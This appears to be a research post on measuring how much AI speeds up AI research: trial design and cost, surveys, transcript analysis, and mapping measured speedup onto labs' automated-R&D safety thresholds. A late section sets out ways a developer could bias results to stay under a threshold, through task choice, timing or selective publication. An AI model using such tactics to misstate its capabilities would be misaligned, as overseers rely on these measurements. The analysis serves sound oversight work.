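The early-2025 trial was fairly cheap. Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of recordings, which covered 29% of the time the developers worked, so the developers worked about 490 hours in total. At $150 an hour, that is about $74,000. Calls, surveys and preparing lists of issues took less than five hours per developer, which would add at most $12,000. These figures exclude the experimenters' time.

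An AI company already pays its researchers to do the tasks in its backlog, so a trial mainly requires extra time for the control tasks, which researchers do without AI. If 180 control tasks take 8 hours each instead of the 4 they would take with AI, the company loses 720 researcher hours.

The table adds the other costs of such a trial, with 60 participants and 180 tasks per condition, assuming a researcher costs the company $500 an hour, or about $1 million a year.

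| Item | Calculation | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time without AI | 180 tasks × 4 hours | 720 | $360,000 |
| Training, forecasts and time records | 60 people × 5 hours | 300 | $150,000 |
| Grading | 360 tasks × 2 graders × half an hour | 360 | $180,000 |
| Design, sampling and analysis | 2 people × 6 weeks | 480 | $240,000 |
| AI use avoided in the control group | 90 days × $2,400 | | −$216,000 |
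| Total | | 1,860 | $714,000 |

If the true speedup were 2x, this trial would give an interval of about 1.7x to 2.3x, allowing for a τ of 0.3.

The AI row assumes that each researcher uses $2,400 of AI per day at list prices, which is The Rundown AI's figure for the median OpenAI researcher in October 2026. With AI, the 180 control tasks would have taken 720 hours, or 90 eight-hour days. The treatment group also uses $216,000 of AI, but the company would have spent that without a trial.

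The saving is the least certain figure in the table. Running the models probably costs the company less than the list prices customers pay. Use also varies widely between people. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest users' AI use at up to $23,000 a day, nearly six times the assumed cost of their time. The figure will also go out of date quickly, because use has recently been doubling about every month (Emberson, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*). A company should therefore budget in hours first and treat any saving on AI as a bonus.

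Fixed tasks take up more working time than backlog tasks, because all of the time spent on them is extra work. With the same task times, participants would spend 1,440 hours in the control condition and 720 in the treatment condition. The total of 2,160 hours is three times the 720 lost with backlog tasks.

The company can reduce the lost time by assigning fewer tasks to the control condition. With 135 control tasks and 270 AI tasks, the trial would be as precise as with 180 of each, if task times vary equally in both conditions. The extra time would fall from 720 hours to 540, but the company would have to grade 45 more tasks. People might also be more willing to join if they had to give up AI on only a third of their tasks.

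### Whether a lab can spare the time

A trial would take up so little of an AI company's total research time that the company could run one even if its researchers are busy. For a company with 500 researchers, 720 hours is less than an hour and a half each, or 0.7% of their working time over five weeks. Even the full 1,860 hours is less than four hours each. The burden would fall mostly on the 60 participants, but each would lose only about 12 hours to working without AI.

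These figures assume a 2x speedup on the control tasks. Researchers' valuation of AI implies a similar loss. The Rundown AI reports that in an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If working without agents reduces a researcher's output by 40%, the trial would lose the equivalent of 576 of its 1,440 hours of control work. The answers were hypothetical, so this is only a rough check.

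The objection is stronger for some people and tasks than for others. If everyone is waiting for one engineer to fix a training run, making her work without AI could waste far more of her colleagues' time than of her own. The company can exempt such tasks before assignment. The trial would also be a greater burden on a lab with 30 researchers, since 720 hours is three working days for each of them.

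Companies accept larger interruptions for safety. In summer 2026, after a security incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it made its research environments more secure.

Measuring acceleration without a trial takes time too. METR's assessment of Anthropic used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly 1,100 hours, not counting Anthropic's staff time. METR estimated that progress was 1.9 times the historical rate, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A task trial with about 30 tasks per condition would be as precise in relative terms, but it would measure task speedup instead of the company's pace of progress, so it couldn't replace the assessment.

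The extra labor becomes a more serious problem when the company needs great precision. To distinguish a 1.9x speedup from a 2x speedup, researchers would have to do about 2,300 eight-hour tasks by hand, which would take about 8,700 more hours than doing them with AI. Repeating a trial for every new model adds more hours.

If researchers take on larger tasks as AI improves, each control task will also take more extra time. At a 10x speedup, a task that takes 4 hours with AI would take 40 by hand, so 180 control tasks would require 6,480 extra hours. But fewer tasks are enough to detect a speedup that large. With 30 per condition, the extra time would be 1,080 hours and the interval would run from about 7x to 14x.

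## How can results be kept current as new models arrive?

A trial measures the speedup from one model, and companies now replace their models within months. OpenAI had begun rolling out GPT-6 Astra by September 8, 2026, according to The Rundown AI. By November 17, Epoch AI was reporting test results for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. If OpenAI had started work on a trial of GPT-6 Astra on September 8, with five weeks of tasks and six weeks of design and analysis, the result would have arrived on November 24, when the model was already out of date.

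Release dates also come too late for planning trials, because a lab's staff can use a model before customers do. OpenAI was running training experiments on Astra-class models in July, weeks before the rollout. A lab should therefore plan to test each model when its researchers first get it. It should also use one fixed version throughout the trial, because an unreleased model may change from week to week.

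Few companies would repeat a trial of 1,860 staff hours for every model. They can save work by keeping the same participants, writing fixed tasks in bulk and comparing each model only with the one before it. Between trials they can use surveys and logs, if they know roughly how wrong these are.

### Reusing people and tasks

A *standing panel* is a group of engineers who agree to take part in every trial for, say, a year. The company trains them once and can compare each person's results with their earlier ones. It should keep pay and rules the same in every trial, unlike the follow-up trial by Becker and colleagues, which cut the pay.

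People also leave panels, and those who leave may be the ones who depend most on AI. Suppose half of a 40-person panel gets a 1.2x speedup and half gets 2x, so the overall speedup is 1.5x. A new model then raises everyone's speedup by 10%, which should bring the overall speedup to 1.65x. But ten of the people with the larger gains quit because they dislike working without AI. The remaining 30 have an overall speedup of 1.52x, so the new model seems to have made almost no difference. Comparing only the people who took part both times would show the 10% gain.

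Fixed tasks need a different precaution, because an engineer can attempt each one only once and a model may have seen old tasks in training. The company can write a large reserve of tasks at the start, divide it at random into sets, and open one set for each new model. Jaffe and Sherburn reported that their tasks took an average of 30 hours each to write. At that rate, 40 tasks would take 1,200 hours and would be enough for five trials of eight tasks each.

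Random division makes the sets equally hard on average, but one set of eight can easily be harder than another. So the company should retest the old model on the new set instead of reusing its times from the previous set. The company must also keep agent transcripts from the trial out of its training data, or the next model may have seen the solutions.

### Running the trial continuously

In a *rolling trial*, the experiment continues but the models in it change. When a new model arrives, the company adds it as a condition, and it retires the oldest model once it has enough data. Medical researchers use a similar design, called a platform trial, to test a changing list of drugs. In this possible timetable, the company randomly assigns 70 tasks in each eight-week period:

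| Weeks | No AI | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 35 tasks | 35 tasks | | |
| 9–16 | | 35 tasks | 35 tasks | |
| 17–24 | | | 35 tasks | 35 tasks |

Only the first period requires anyone to work without AI. After that, the control group uses the previous model, as in METR's fixed-task pilot.

The company should compare models only on tasks from the same period. Suppose tasks with Model A average 4 hours in weeks 1–8 but 5 hours in weeks 9–16, because the team has moved to a harder project. Tasks with Model B, which are all from weeks 9–16, average 4 hours. Model B's speedup over Model A is 5 ÷ 4, or 1.25x. Using Model A's average over both periods, 4.5 hours, would give only 1.13x.

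A rolling trial can start testing a new model within days, because the participants, time records and graders are already in place. But it continually interrupts people's work, and the company has to keep old models running.

### Looking at results early

Eight weeks is still a long wait, so the company will want to look at the results sooner. But each extra look increases the probability of getting a significant result by chance. If an AI makes no difference and the company checks at the 5% level after each third of the tasks, it will wrongly report an effect in about 11% of trials.

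A *stopping rule* prevents this by setting the number of looks in advance and requiring stronger evidence at the early ones. Under the O'Brien–Fleming rule, which is common in medicine, a trial with three equally spaced looks can stop if the difference in log time is at least 3.47 standard errors from zero at the first look, 2.45 at the second or 2.00 at the third. These thresholds keep the overall rate of false alarms at 5%.

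Suppose a company plans 60 tasks per condition, and task times vary as much as in the early-2025 trial. If the true speedup is 2x, the company's trial will stop after 20 tasks per condition slightly more than half the time, and will almost always stop by 40.

However, trials that stop early tend to exaggerate the effect. This trial can stop at the first look only if it measures a speedup of about 1.97x or more. If the true speedup were only 1.5x, about 8% of trials would still reach that figure by luck, and those trials would all overstate the speedup by at least 30%.

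A company that mainly wants to know the size of the speedup should instead stop when the estimate is precise enough, whatever its value. The timetable uses 35 tasks per condition because, with a σ of 0.62, that gives a standard error of about 0.15 on the log scale. The company can also end a comparison because a new model has arrived, as long as the results so far didn't influence the timing.

### Linking each model to the last

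Each period in the timetable compares only two conditions, so the company has to multiply the results from successive periods to estimate Model C's speedup over no AI. Suppose Model A gives a 1.5x speedup over no AI, Model B gives 1.4x over Model A, and Model C gives 1.3x over Model B. The estimate is then 1.5 × 1.4 × 1.3, or 2.73x.

The uncertainty grows with each link. Multiplying ratios is the same as adding their logarithms, and if the errors are independent, their variances add up too. With a standard error of 0.15 for each of the three links:

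variance of the log product = 0.15² + 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.0675

standard error = √0.0675 ≈ 0.26

uncertainty factor = e^(1.96 × 0.26) ≈ 1.7

Dividing and multiplying 2.73x by this factor gives a 95% interval of about 1.6x to 4.5x. A single link is uncertain by a factor of only 1.34. To make the product as precise as a single link, the company would need three times as many tasks in every link, or about 105 per condition.

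It would take far fewer resources to add 35 AI-free tasks in weeks 17–24 and compare Model C with no AI directly. This would also test the chain, because if the direct result differed from 2.73x by more than chance could explain, the company would know that at least one link was biased or that conditions had changed.

Biases are more dangerous than random errors, which partly cancel out. If engineers withhold the tasks that suit the newer model best, and this makes every link 10% too low, the product of three links will be 27% too low.

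### When linking fails

Multiplying the speedups from successive trials makes sense only if the trials all cover the same work. Suppose a bug fix takes 10 hours by hand and 5 with either Model A or Model B, while a data analysis takes 10 hours by hand or with Model A, but 2 with Model B. The first trial uses only bug fixes and measures a 2x speedup for Model A over no AI. The second uses only analyses and measures a 5x speedup for Model B over Model A. The product is 10x, but Model B doesn't speed up either task that much. For one bug fix and one analysis together, its speedup over no AI is 20 ÷ 7, or about 2.86x.

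A company could easily make this mistake, because people give better models harder work and the backlog changes as models improve. To avoid it, the company should include a core set of task types with fixed weights in every trial and report results for new types separately.

Changes in skill also make the chained estimate wrong. Suppose a task takes 4 hours by hand and 3 hours with Model A when engineers first try it, a 1.33x speedup. A year later, practice has cut the time with Model A to 2 hours, and the task takes 1 hour with Model B, a 2x speedup over Model A. Multiplying the two speedups gives 2.67x, although engineers with Model B are four times as fast as they would be by hand. The product leaves out the drop from 3 hours to 2 that came from practice with Model A.

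The comparison will instead overstate Model B's advantage if engineers have forgotten how to get good results from Model A, or if the company has redesigned its tools around Model B.

### Surveys, transcripts and code records

Between trials, a company can use easier measures that don't require anyone to work without AI. Published examples from 2026 include surveys by METR, Anthropic and OpenAI, and METR's analysis of coding-agent transcripts. Epoch AI also studied OpenAI's public Codex repository.

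| Measure | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR's survey | 349 technical workers, February to April | Median of 3x for speed, 1.4x to 2x for value |
| Anthropic's survey | 130 people, published in April | 4x |
| OpenAI's survey | 101 people, published in November | Median would trade 40% of headcount for agents |
| METR's transcript analysis | 5,305 transcripts from 7 staff, January | 1.5x to 13x |
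| Epoch AI's repository study | Merged code from 41 core contributors, April 2025 to June 2026 | 8% of working days above 24 hours of unaided work |

METR was the most careful about what its survey measured. To measure speed, it asked how much longer people's tasks would have taken without AI. Its questions about value included how many months people would have needed to deliver equally valuable work, and how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire. The answers were lower for value than for speed, as one would expect if people use AI for low-value Cadillac tasks.

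The sample was not representative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and 37% of the sample were academics or PhD students. METR also suspects that some answers were too high. It examined the seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. Two had public work that METR could check, and it concluded that both had overstated their gains.

Respondents estimated their gain in value from AI in March 2025 at 1.3x. That was during METR's early-2025 trial, in which developers with AI worked at 0.84x speed. The trial involved different people and measured time rather than value, so this is only a hint that the survey answers are inflated. METR wants to survey the same respondents again in March 2027 and compare what they report then with their current forecast of 2.5x. This would test whether their answers are consistent, but consistent answers could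 still be wrong.

Anthropic's 4x figure is harder to interpret because the company hasn't made clear what it means. METR describes the survey as a Slack poll and notes that the surveys for two earlier models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, each had fewer than 20 respondents. Changes between surveys are therefore weak evidence of progress. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February risk report found that the survey cited there provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions.

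In a newer survey about individual tasks, reported in *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), 59% of Anthropic staff said a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. The question covered tasks that AI is well suited for, so even accurate answers wouldn't give the speedup across a whole job.

OpenAI instead asked people how much headcount they would trade for agents. The Rundown AI reports a median answer of 40%, which suggests that six people with agents produce as much as ten without them, so agents multiply each person's output by 10 ÷ 6, or 1.67x. But this assumes that output is proportional to headcount. If a team of ten is short of compute, losing four people may reduce its output by less than 40%, and the implied gain is smaller. Loyalty to colleagues could also have made people less willing to give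 up headcount, in which case the answers understate the gain.

When METR asked a similar question, the median respondent said they would sacrifice 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR suggests giving the choice real consequences by taking AI away from respondents for a month with some probability. If respondents lost access at random, the survey could also serve as a small randomized trial.

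Transcript analysis avoids asking people to imagine working without AI. METR adapted the method from earlier work by Anthropic. One language model summarises what the agent did, and another estimates how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the parts that succeeded. The time a person spent is the total of all ten-minute windows in which they typed at least one message. Dividing the estimate by this total gives the time savings.

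Both numbers can be wrong. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of 2 to 3 of the 34 that METR staff made, and most were higher. Time spent reading without typing is also not counted, which inflates the savings further. Several staff members estimated their own speedup for a few days, and all their estimates were lower than the calculated speedup.

Epoch AI's study needs only the merged code. Three AI models estimate how long each change would take unaided, and the study uses the median. In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of core contributors' working days produced code estimated to take at least 24 hours unaided, up from 2.0% a year earlier. The 2.0% represents only two of 101 days, but the share was even lower in the third quarter of 2025, at 0.7% of 422 days.

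The models ranked the changes by size in nearly the same order, but for the typical change, the highest time estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If every estimate is double the true time, the 8.2% are really days with at least 12 hours of unaided work, which an engineer could manage without AI. A constant error wouldn't explain the rise, though, so this measure is better for following a trend than for finding the size of the speedup.

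Tracking the same people over time makes trends more reliable. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that individual employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools, so the rise can't be due only to hiring more productive people. But employees may have adopted a tool when their work happened to suit it. Records can also miss new tools. OpenAI warns that its usage figures don't cover all coding agents, because the tools change so quickly.

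### Calibrating cheap measures with a trial

A company can *calibrate* a quick measure, such as self-reported speedup, by collecting it from the same people in the same weeks as a trial and comparing the results. Suppose the trial finds a 1.5x speedup and participants report 3x. The correction factor is 1.5 ÷ 3, or 0.5. If staff report 4x with the next model, the corrected estimate is 2x.

This estimate includes the errors of the trial and both surveys. If the standard error is 0.15 for the trial and 0.1 for each survey, the combined standard error is √(0.15² + 0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.21. The 95% interval is then about 1.3x to 3x, even if people exaggerate by exactly the same factor as before.

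A trial can also test how accurately AI models estimate unaided time. METR compared its model's estimates with other estimates, because it didn't know how long the tasks would have taken by hand. In a trial with an AI-free control group, the company records how long the control tasks take. It could give the models the finished code from those tasks, as Epoch AI did with merged changes, and compare their estimates with the recorded times. If the estimates averaged 6 hours and the recorded times averaged 4, the company could multiply later estimates by two-thirds. It would still have to watch for padding in AI-assisted code.

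### Why a correction may not last

A better model can change what people use AI for, and therefore how far a quick estimate, such as one based on transcripts, is from the true speedup. Suppose an engineer's regular work would take 20 hours by hand and takes 10 with the old model. She also spends 1 hour using the model for extra tasks, which would take 5 hours by hand and which she would skip without it. The speedup estimated from her transcripts is 25 ÷ 11, or 2.27x. The speedup measured in a trial on her regular work is 2x, so the correction factor for the old model is 2 ÷ 2.27, or 0.88.

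With the new model, her regular work takes 8 hours instead of 20, a 2.5x speedup. She now also spends 4 hours building dashboards and tools that would take 60 hours by hand. The speedup estimated from the transcripts is 80 ÷ 12, or 6.67x. Multiplying by 0.88 gives 5.9x, more than twice the true speedup on her regular work.

Calibration can also change the answers it is supposed to correct. METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group in its survey, possibly because they knew that people had overestimated their speedup in the early-2025 trial. If a company tells its staff that they reported 3x when the trial found 1.5x, they may give lower answers next time, and halving those answers would make the estimate too low. The company could withhold the correction factor from respondents, but that would be harder if it published the trial's result.

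Replacing the model that reads the transcripts causes a similar problem, since two models' time estimates can differ by a factor of 2.5. The company should use the same version throughout, or run the new one on old transcripts before comparing results.

Developers can correct new estimates of speedup using an old trial without running another experiment, but the correction may not be accurate for new models. Developers in the early-2025 trial believed they had a 1.25x speedup when the measured figure was 0.84x, which gives a correction factor of 0.67. Applying that factor to Anthropic's 4x would give 2.7x. But the developers in the trial worked on one issue at a time with much weaker tools, and nobody knows whether people who supervise several agents overestimate their speedup more or less than those developers did.

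A company can use a rolling trial to check a correction factor without asking anyone to work without AI. If staff report speedups of 3x with the old model and 4x with the new one, a constant correction factor implies that they work 1.33 times as fast with the new model as with the old. The trial measures that ratio directly. If it finds 1.1x with a narrow interval, staff are overestimating the improvement, and the company should run a new AI-free comparison before using the old correction again.

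## What would a measured speedup say about a safety threshold?

Published safety thresholds mostly refer to the pace of AI progress, not to how long tasks take, so a developer that measures a 2x task speedup hasn't necessarily reached a 2x threshold. To compare a trial's result with such a threshold, the developer has to convert task speedup into researcher uplift, and then researcher uplift into R&D acceleration. Each conversion relies on assumptions that the trial doesn't test.

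### What the thresholds refer to

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, has a detailed threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. It will also consider it met if two things are true:

1. Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities. The comparison is with the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.
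2. Automation of research or engineering is plausibly a substantial cause of the doubling, as opposed to factors such as more staff or more compute.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. The table paraphrases the versions from April and September 2025.

| Framework | Threshold | Closest meaning of speedup |
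|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Twice the rate of progress in AI capabilities | R&D acceleration of 2x |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | As useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Researcher uplift, with no number |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | A generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | R&D acceleration of 5x |
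| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI use that makes AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | R&D acceleration, with no number |

None of these thresholds refers to task speedup. OpenAI's High threshold is the closest to what a trial can measure. A lab with engineers to spare could test it directly by giving some researchers the AI and others a human assistant.

Readers could have taken an earlier version of Anthropic's threshold to mean doubling researchers' productivity, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). In April, the company clarified that the threshold meant doubling progress in capabilities.

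That is a demanding standard because AI progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which is equivalent to having nine times as much compute. A year at double the rate would produce two normal years of progress, equivalent to 9 × 9 = 81 times as much compute.

### From coding speedup to researcher uplift

Suppose a trial finds that AI makes coding 8x as fast, and researchers spent half their time coding before AI. The effect on their total output depends on how useful extra code is without more of their other work, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. Kwa's model represents this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily more of one kind of work makes up for less of another:

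U = (β × g^(σ−1) + 1 − β)^(1 ÷ (σ−1))

U is researcher uplift, g is the speedup per hour of coding, and β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI.

If σ is 0, researchers need coding and other work in fixed proportion. Work that used to take a 40-hour week now takes 20 hours of other work and 2.5 hours of coding, so the uplift is 40 ÷ 22.5, or 1.78x. As σ approaches 1, the formula approaches g^β (the Cobb-Douglas case), and the uplift approaches the square root of 8, or 2.83x.

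| σ | Researcher uplift from an 8x coding speedup | Share of time spent coding with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportion) | 1.78x | 11% |
| 0.5 | 2.18x | 26% |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2.83x | 50% |
| 2 | 4.5x | 89% |

Kwa's own estimate starts from the eightfold rise in merged code per person at Anthropic. That rise equals the hourly speedup only when σ is 1, because otherwise AI changes how much time people spend coding. The rise in code gives a narrower range for uplift than the hourly speedup does. For any σ from 0.5 to 2, an eightfold rise in code implies an uplift between 2.75x and 2.91x, while an eightfold hourly speedup, which is what a trial would measure, implies one between 2.18x and 4.5x.

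Kwa therefore prefers to estimate uplift from code output, but much of the extra code may be worth little. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Nate Rush, who co-led METR's early-2025 trial, suggested in a comment on Kwa's draft that the rise in real code might be closer to 2.5x, after allowing for longer code and code of very low value. The Cobb-Douglas uplift would then be only 1.58x.

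A trial with tasks fixed in advance avoids this problem, because padding doesn't count as output. The company can then use a time diary to narrow down σ. If coding is 8x as fast and now takes about a quarter of researchers' time instead of half, σ is about 0.5 and the uplift is about 2.2x. This estimate assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, but Kwa suspects that some of them write more code because AI has made it more fun.

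Kwa also argues against the fixed-proportion case. If coding was half the work and researchers needed coding and other work in strict proportion, even instant coding could only double their code output. Anthropic's code output rose far more than that. The 1.78x figure is therefore probably too low for an 8x speedup, unless most of the extra code is padding or work that hardly matters.

The share of time spent coding before AI is also uncertain, and few companies will have recorded it. If this share, β, is 0.3 instead of 0.5, the Cobb-Douglas uplift falls from 2.83x to 1.87x, and if it is 0.7, the uplift rises to 4.29x. The model also assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI made the other half of the work 1.3x as fast, Kwa calculates that the uplift would rise from 2.83x to 3.22x. A trial that samples every phase of research would measure how much AI speeds up work other than coding.

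### From researcher uplift to R&D acceleration

The second step can use the formula from Ryan Greenblatt's Redwood Research post on Mythos, in which labour speed has an exponent of 0.55 and experiment compute has an exponent of 0.45. With compute held fixed, the pace doubles when researcher uplift reaches 2^(1 ÷ 0.55), or about 3.5x. Kwa thinks an uplift this large would require AI to automate more than 90% of coding.

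The four uplifts in the table above would make research 1.37x, 1.54x, 1.77x and 2.29x as fast. So the same 8x coding speedup could put a company above or below a 2x threshold, depending on a value of σ that nobody has measured directly.

The labour exponent is uncertain too, with Greenblatt's range running from 0.3 to 0.7, and the formula leaves out larger training runs. If these supply a third of normal progress and keep growing at their usual rate, research has to go 2.5x as fast to double the total. The required uplift is then much higher:

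| Labour exponent | Uplift needed to double the pace of research | Uplift needed to double AI progress, if a third comes from larger training runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10x | 21x |
| 0.5 | 4x | 6.3x |
| 0.55 | 3.5x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 2.7x | 3.7x |

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes this objection and adds another. Allowing for training compute and weighting labour and experiments about equally, Cotra estimates that doubling the rate of progress would at first take a 4x to 9x uplift. But faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to sustain the new pace. Cotra thinks the necessary uplift may be about 10x after several months of acceleration, though it could be substantially higher or lower.

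If Cotra is right, a company could measure a researcher uplift of 3.5x and still be well short of a 2x threshold. Being below the threshold wouldn't make the situation safe, though. Kwa points out that compute is tripling every year, which under Greenblatt's formula raises the pace of research by a factor of 3^0.45, or about 1.6, on top of any gain from AI labour. Earlier progress also depended on growing compute, so not all of this is acceleration. But a company that tracks only the speedup from AI could underestimate how fast its models are improving.

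### METR's estimate without an experiment

METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic skipped both conversions by looking at how fast the models were improving. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the published case relies mainly on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

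The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. According to Brinsa, different assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that adding recent internal models raised it from roughly 1.7x, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9x. METR's figure falls to 1.4x when models from all developers are included. One possible reason is that the public scores understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

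Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. They said a speedup of 1.3x or 3x wouldn't have surprised them.

Benchmark scores can't show why progress sped up. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated since 2023, seemingly because of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic already had such models before October 2025, so they don't fully explain the later rise. But they show that a new training method can speed up progress without AI doing the research. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025.

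METR guessed that by October 2026, AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the total acceleration is 1.9x, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase (0.8 × 0.9), which implies that AI accelerated R&D by about 1.7x. Under Greenblatt's formula, that would take a researcher uplift of 2.7x, or 3.8x if a third of normal progress comes from larger training runs. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speedup at about 12x, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

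A randomized trial with a dozen tasks per condition, and completion times as variable as in the early-2025 trial, could easily distinguish a 3x speedup from a 12x one. It couldn't establish that progress had doubled, because it would compare current work with and without AI, not this year's progress with that of earlier years. But it could test whether AI could plausibly have caused a doubling. If researcher uplift were only 1.2x, even a labour exponent of 0.7 would give an R&D acceleration of no more than 1.14x, and most of the doubling would have to come from something else.

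Outsiders can't check METR's attribution to AI because of the redactions. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's researchers disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt, who wrote the formula, had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, so he was surprised as well.

### Which number has to cross the line

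Suppose a company has done both conversions and estimates its R&D acceleration at 1.8x, with a 95% interval of 1.3x to 2.5x. The company has crossed a 2x threshold if the upper limit of the interval counts, but not if the estimate itself has to reach 2x. The wording of Anthropic's threshold doesn't specify how certain the company has to be.

The choice matters most when the true figure is near the threshold. The table shows how often a company with an interval this wide would treat a 2x threshold as crossed:

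| Rule | True figure 1.5x | True figure 2x | True figure 2.5x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit must reach 2x | Under 1% | 2.5% | 27% |
| Estimate must reach 2x | 4% | 50% | 91% |
| Upper limit must reach 2x | 59% | 97.5% | Over 99% |

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report shows that the choice of rule can determine whether a developer has crossed a threshold. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company was less confident than before in its public claim to be below 2x, because its task-based tests were no longer registering improvements. Brinsa writes that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just below 2x and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. The company was therefore below the threshold under a rule based on the central estimate, but would have crossed it under a rule based on the upper limit.

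METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra thought in early November that Anthropic had crossed it. On November 10, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that the company based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day before the filing, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think this model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic's threshold includes expected progress, and a trial of the current model can't establish what that progress will be.

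A rule based on the upper limit also gives the company a reason to measure precisely, since a wide interval makes the company more likely to cross the threshold. The company would need about ten times as many tasks to bring the upper limit of the 1.8x estimate below 2x. The other two rules don't give it this incentive. If the lower limit has to reach the threshold, a company can avoid crossing it for years by running trials too small to give a precise estimate.

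But a larger trial reduces only the random error. Even if the company knew its researcher uplift was exactly 2.9x, labour exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 would give a research pace between 1.4x and 2.1x, and adding tasks would not narrow that range. The company should therefore include the uncertainty from both conversions in its interval, or set a second trigger in units that the trial measures. For example, it could act once the upper limit for researcher uplift reaches 2.7x, the lowest figure in the table that could double the pace of research.

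### What each error costs

If a company wrongly concludes that it has crossed a threshold, it takes precautions before it needs them. Anthropic's planned measures for its threshold include unusually strong security, central logs of all critical AI development work, and regular checks of how its models behave. These take money and staff time but would be useful anyway.

A false alarm would be more harmful if the company had to slow down. Anthropic commits to delaying development as needed if it has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It does not promise to pause unconditionally, arguing that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Repeated false alarms could also lead staff to stop taking the threshold seriously.

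If the company wrongly concludes that it hasn't crossed the threshold, AI may be doing much of the research on its successors before the safeguards are ready. This mistake is harder to correct than the opposite one, because the next model may arrive before the next trial ends.

A company can compare the two errors with simple arithmetic. If p is the probability that it has crossed the threshold, it should act when:

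p × cost of a missed crossing > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

If the estimate is 1.8x and the company has no other evidence, the probability p that it has crossed the threshold is about 26%. The company should act if a missed crossing would be at least 2.8 times as harmful as a false alarm. Logging and outside review easily meet that condition. For a six-month delay, people will disagree about how much harm each error would do.

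It would therefore be sensible to use different rules for different safety measures. For example, the company could start the cheap ones when the upper limit reaches 2x and the expensive ones when the estimate itself does. Anthropic suggests that it may make sense to add thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure, with lighter requirements.

### How a developer could lower the result

A company that takes on new obligations at 2x has a reason to prefer a lower figure, but if it also sells AI tools, it has a reason to advertise a higher one. It can report both figures without saying anything false, since a large gain on individual tasks is compatible with a much smaller R&D acceleration.

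Choosing the tasks may be the easiest way to lower a result. A company could fill the trial with work on code its engineers know well, or with research decisions that AI barely affects. It could also change the weights. In the earlier example with six phases of research, the same measurements gave 2.07x with weights from the issue tracker and 1.50x with weights from the researchers' whole week. The lower figure is the better one in that example, so outsiders can't assume a choice is dishonest just because it lowers the result. METR had no wish to hide a speedup, but the pay cut in its follow-up trial probably kept some developers and tasks out, as METR acknowledged.

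Timing can have a similar effect. A company could test a model in its first week, before people have learned to use it, or test the public model while its researchers use a stronger internal one. To avoid the second problem, METR dated Anthropic's unreleased models from when most employees got access. A company could schedule its trial around that date, for instance by starting within two weeks of it.

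A company could also run several trials and publish the one it likes best. Suppose the true speedup is 2x and each trial has the same precision as the 1.8x estimate. If the company runs three, there is a 7 in 8 chance that at least one result will be below 2x, and the lowest will typically be about 1.7x. Nobody who sees only the published trial could tell that it was picked from several.

### Preregistration, outside evaluators and disclosure

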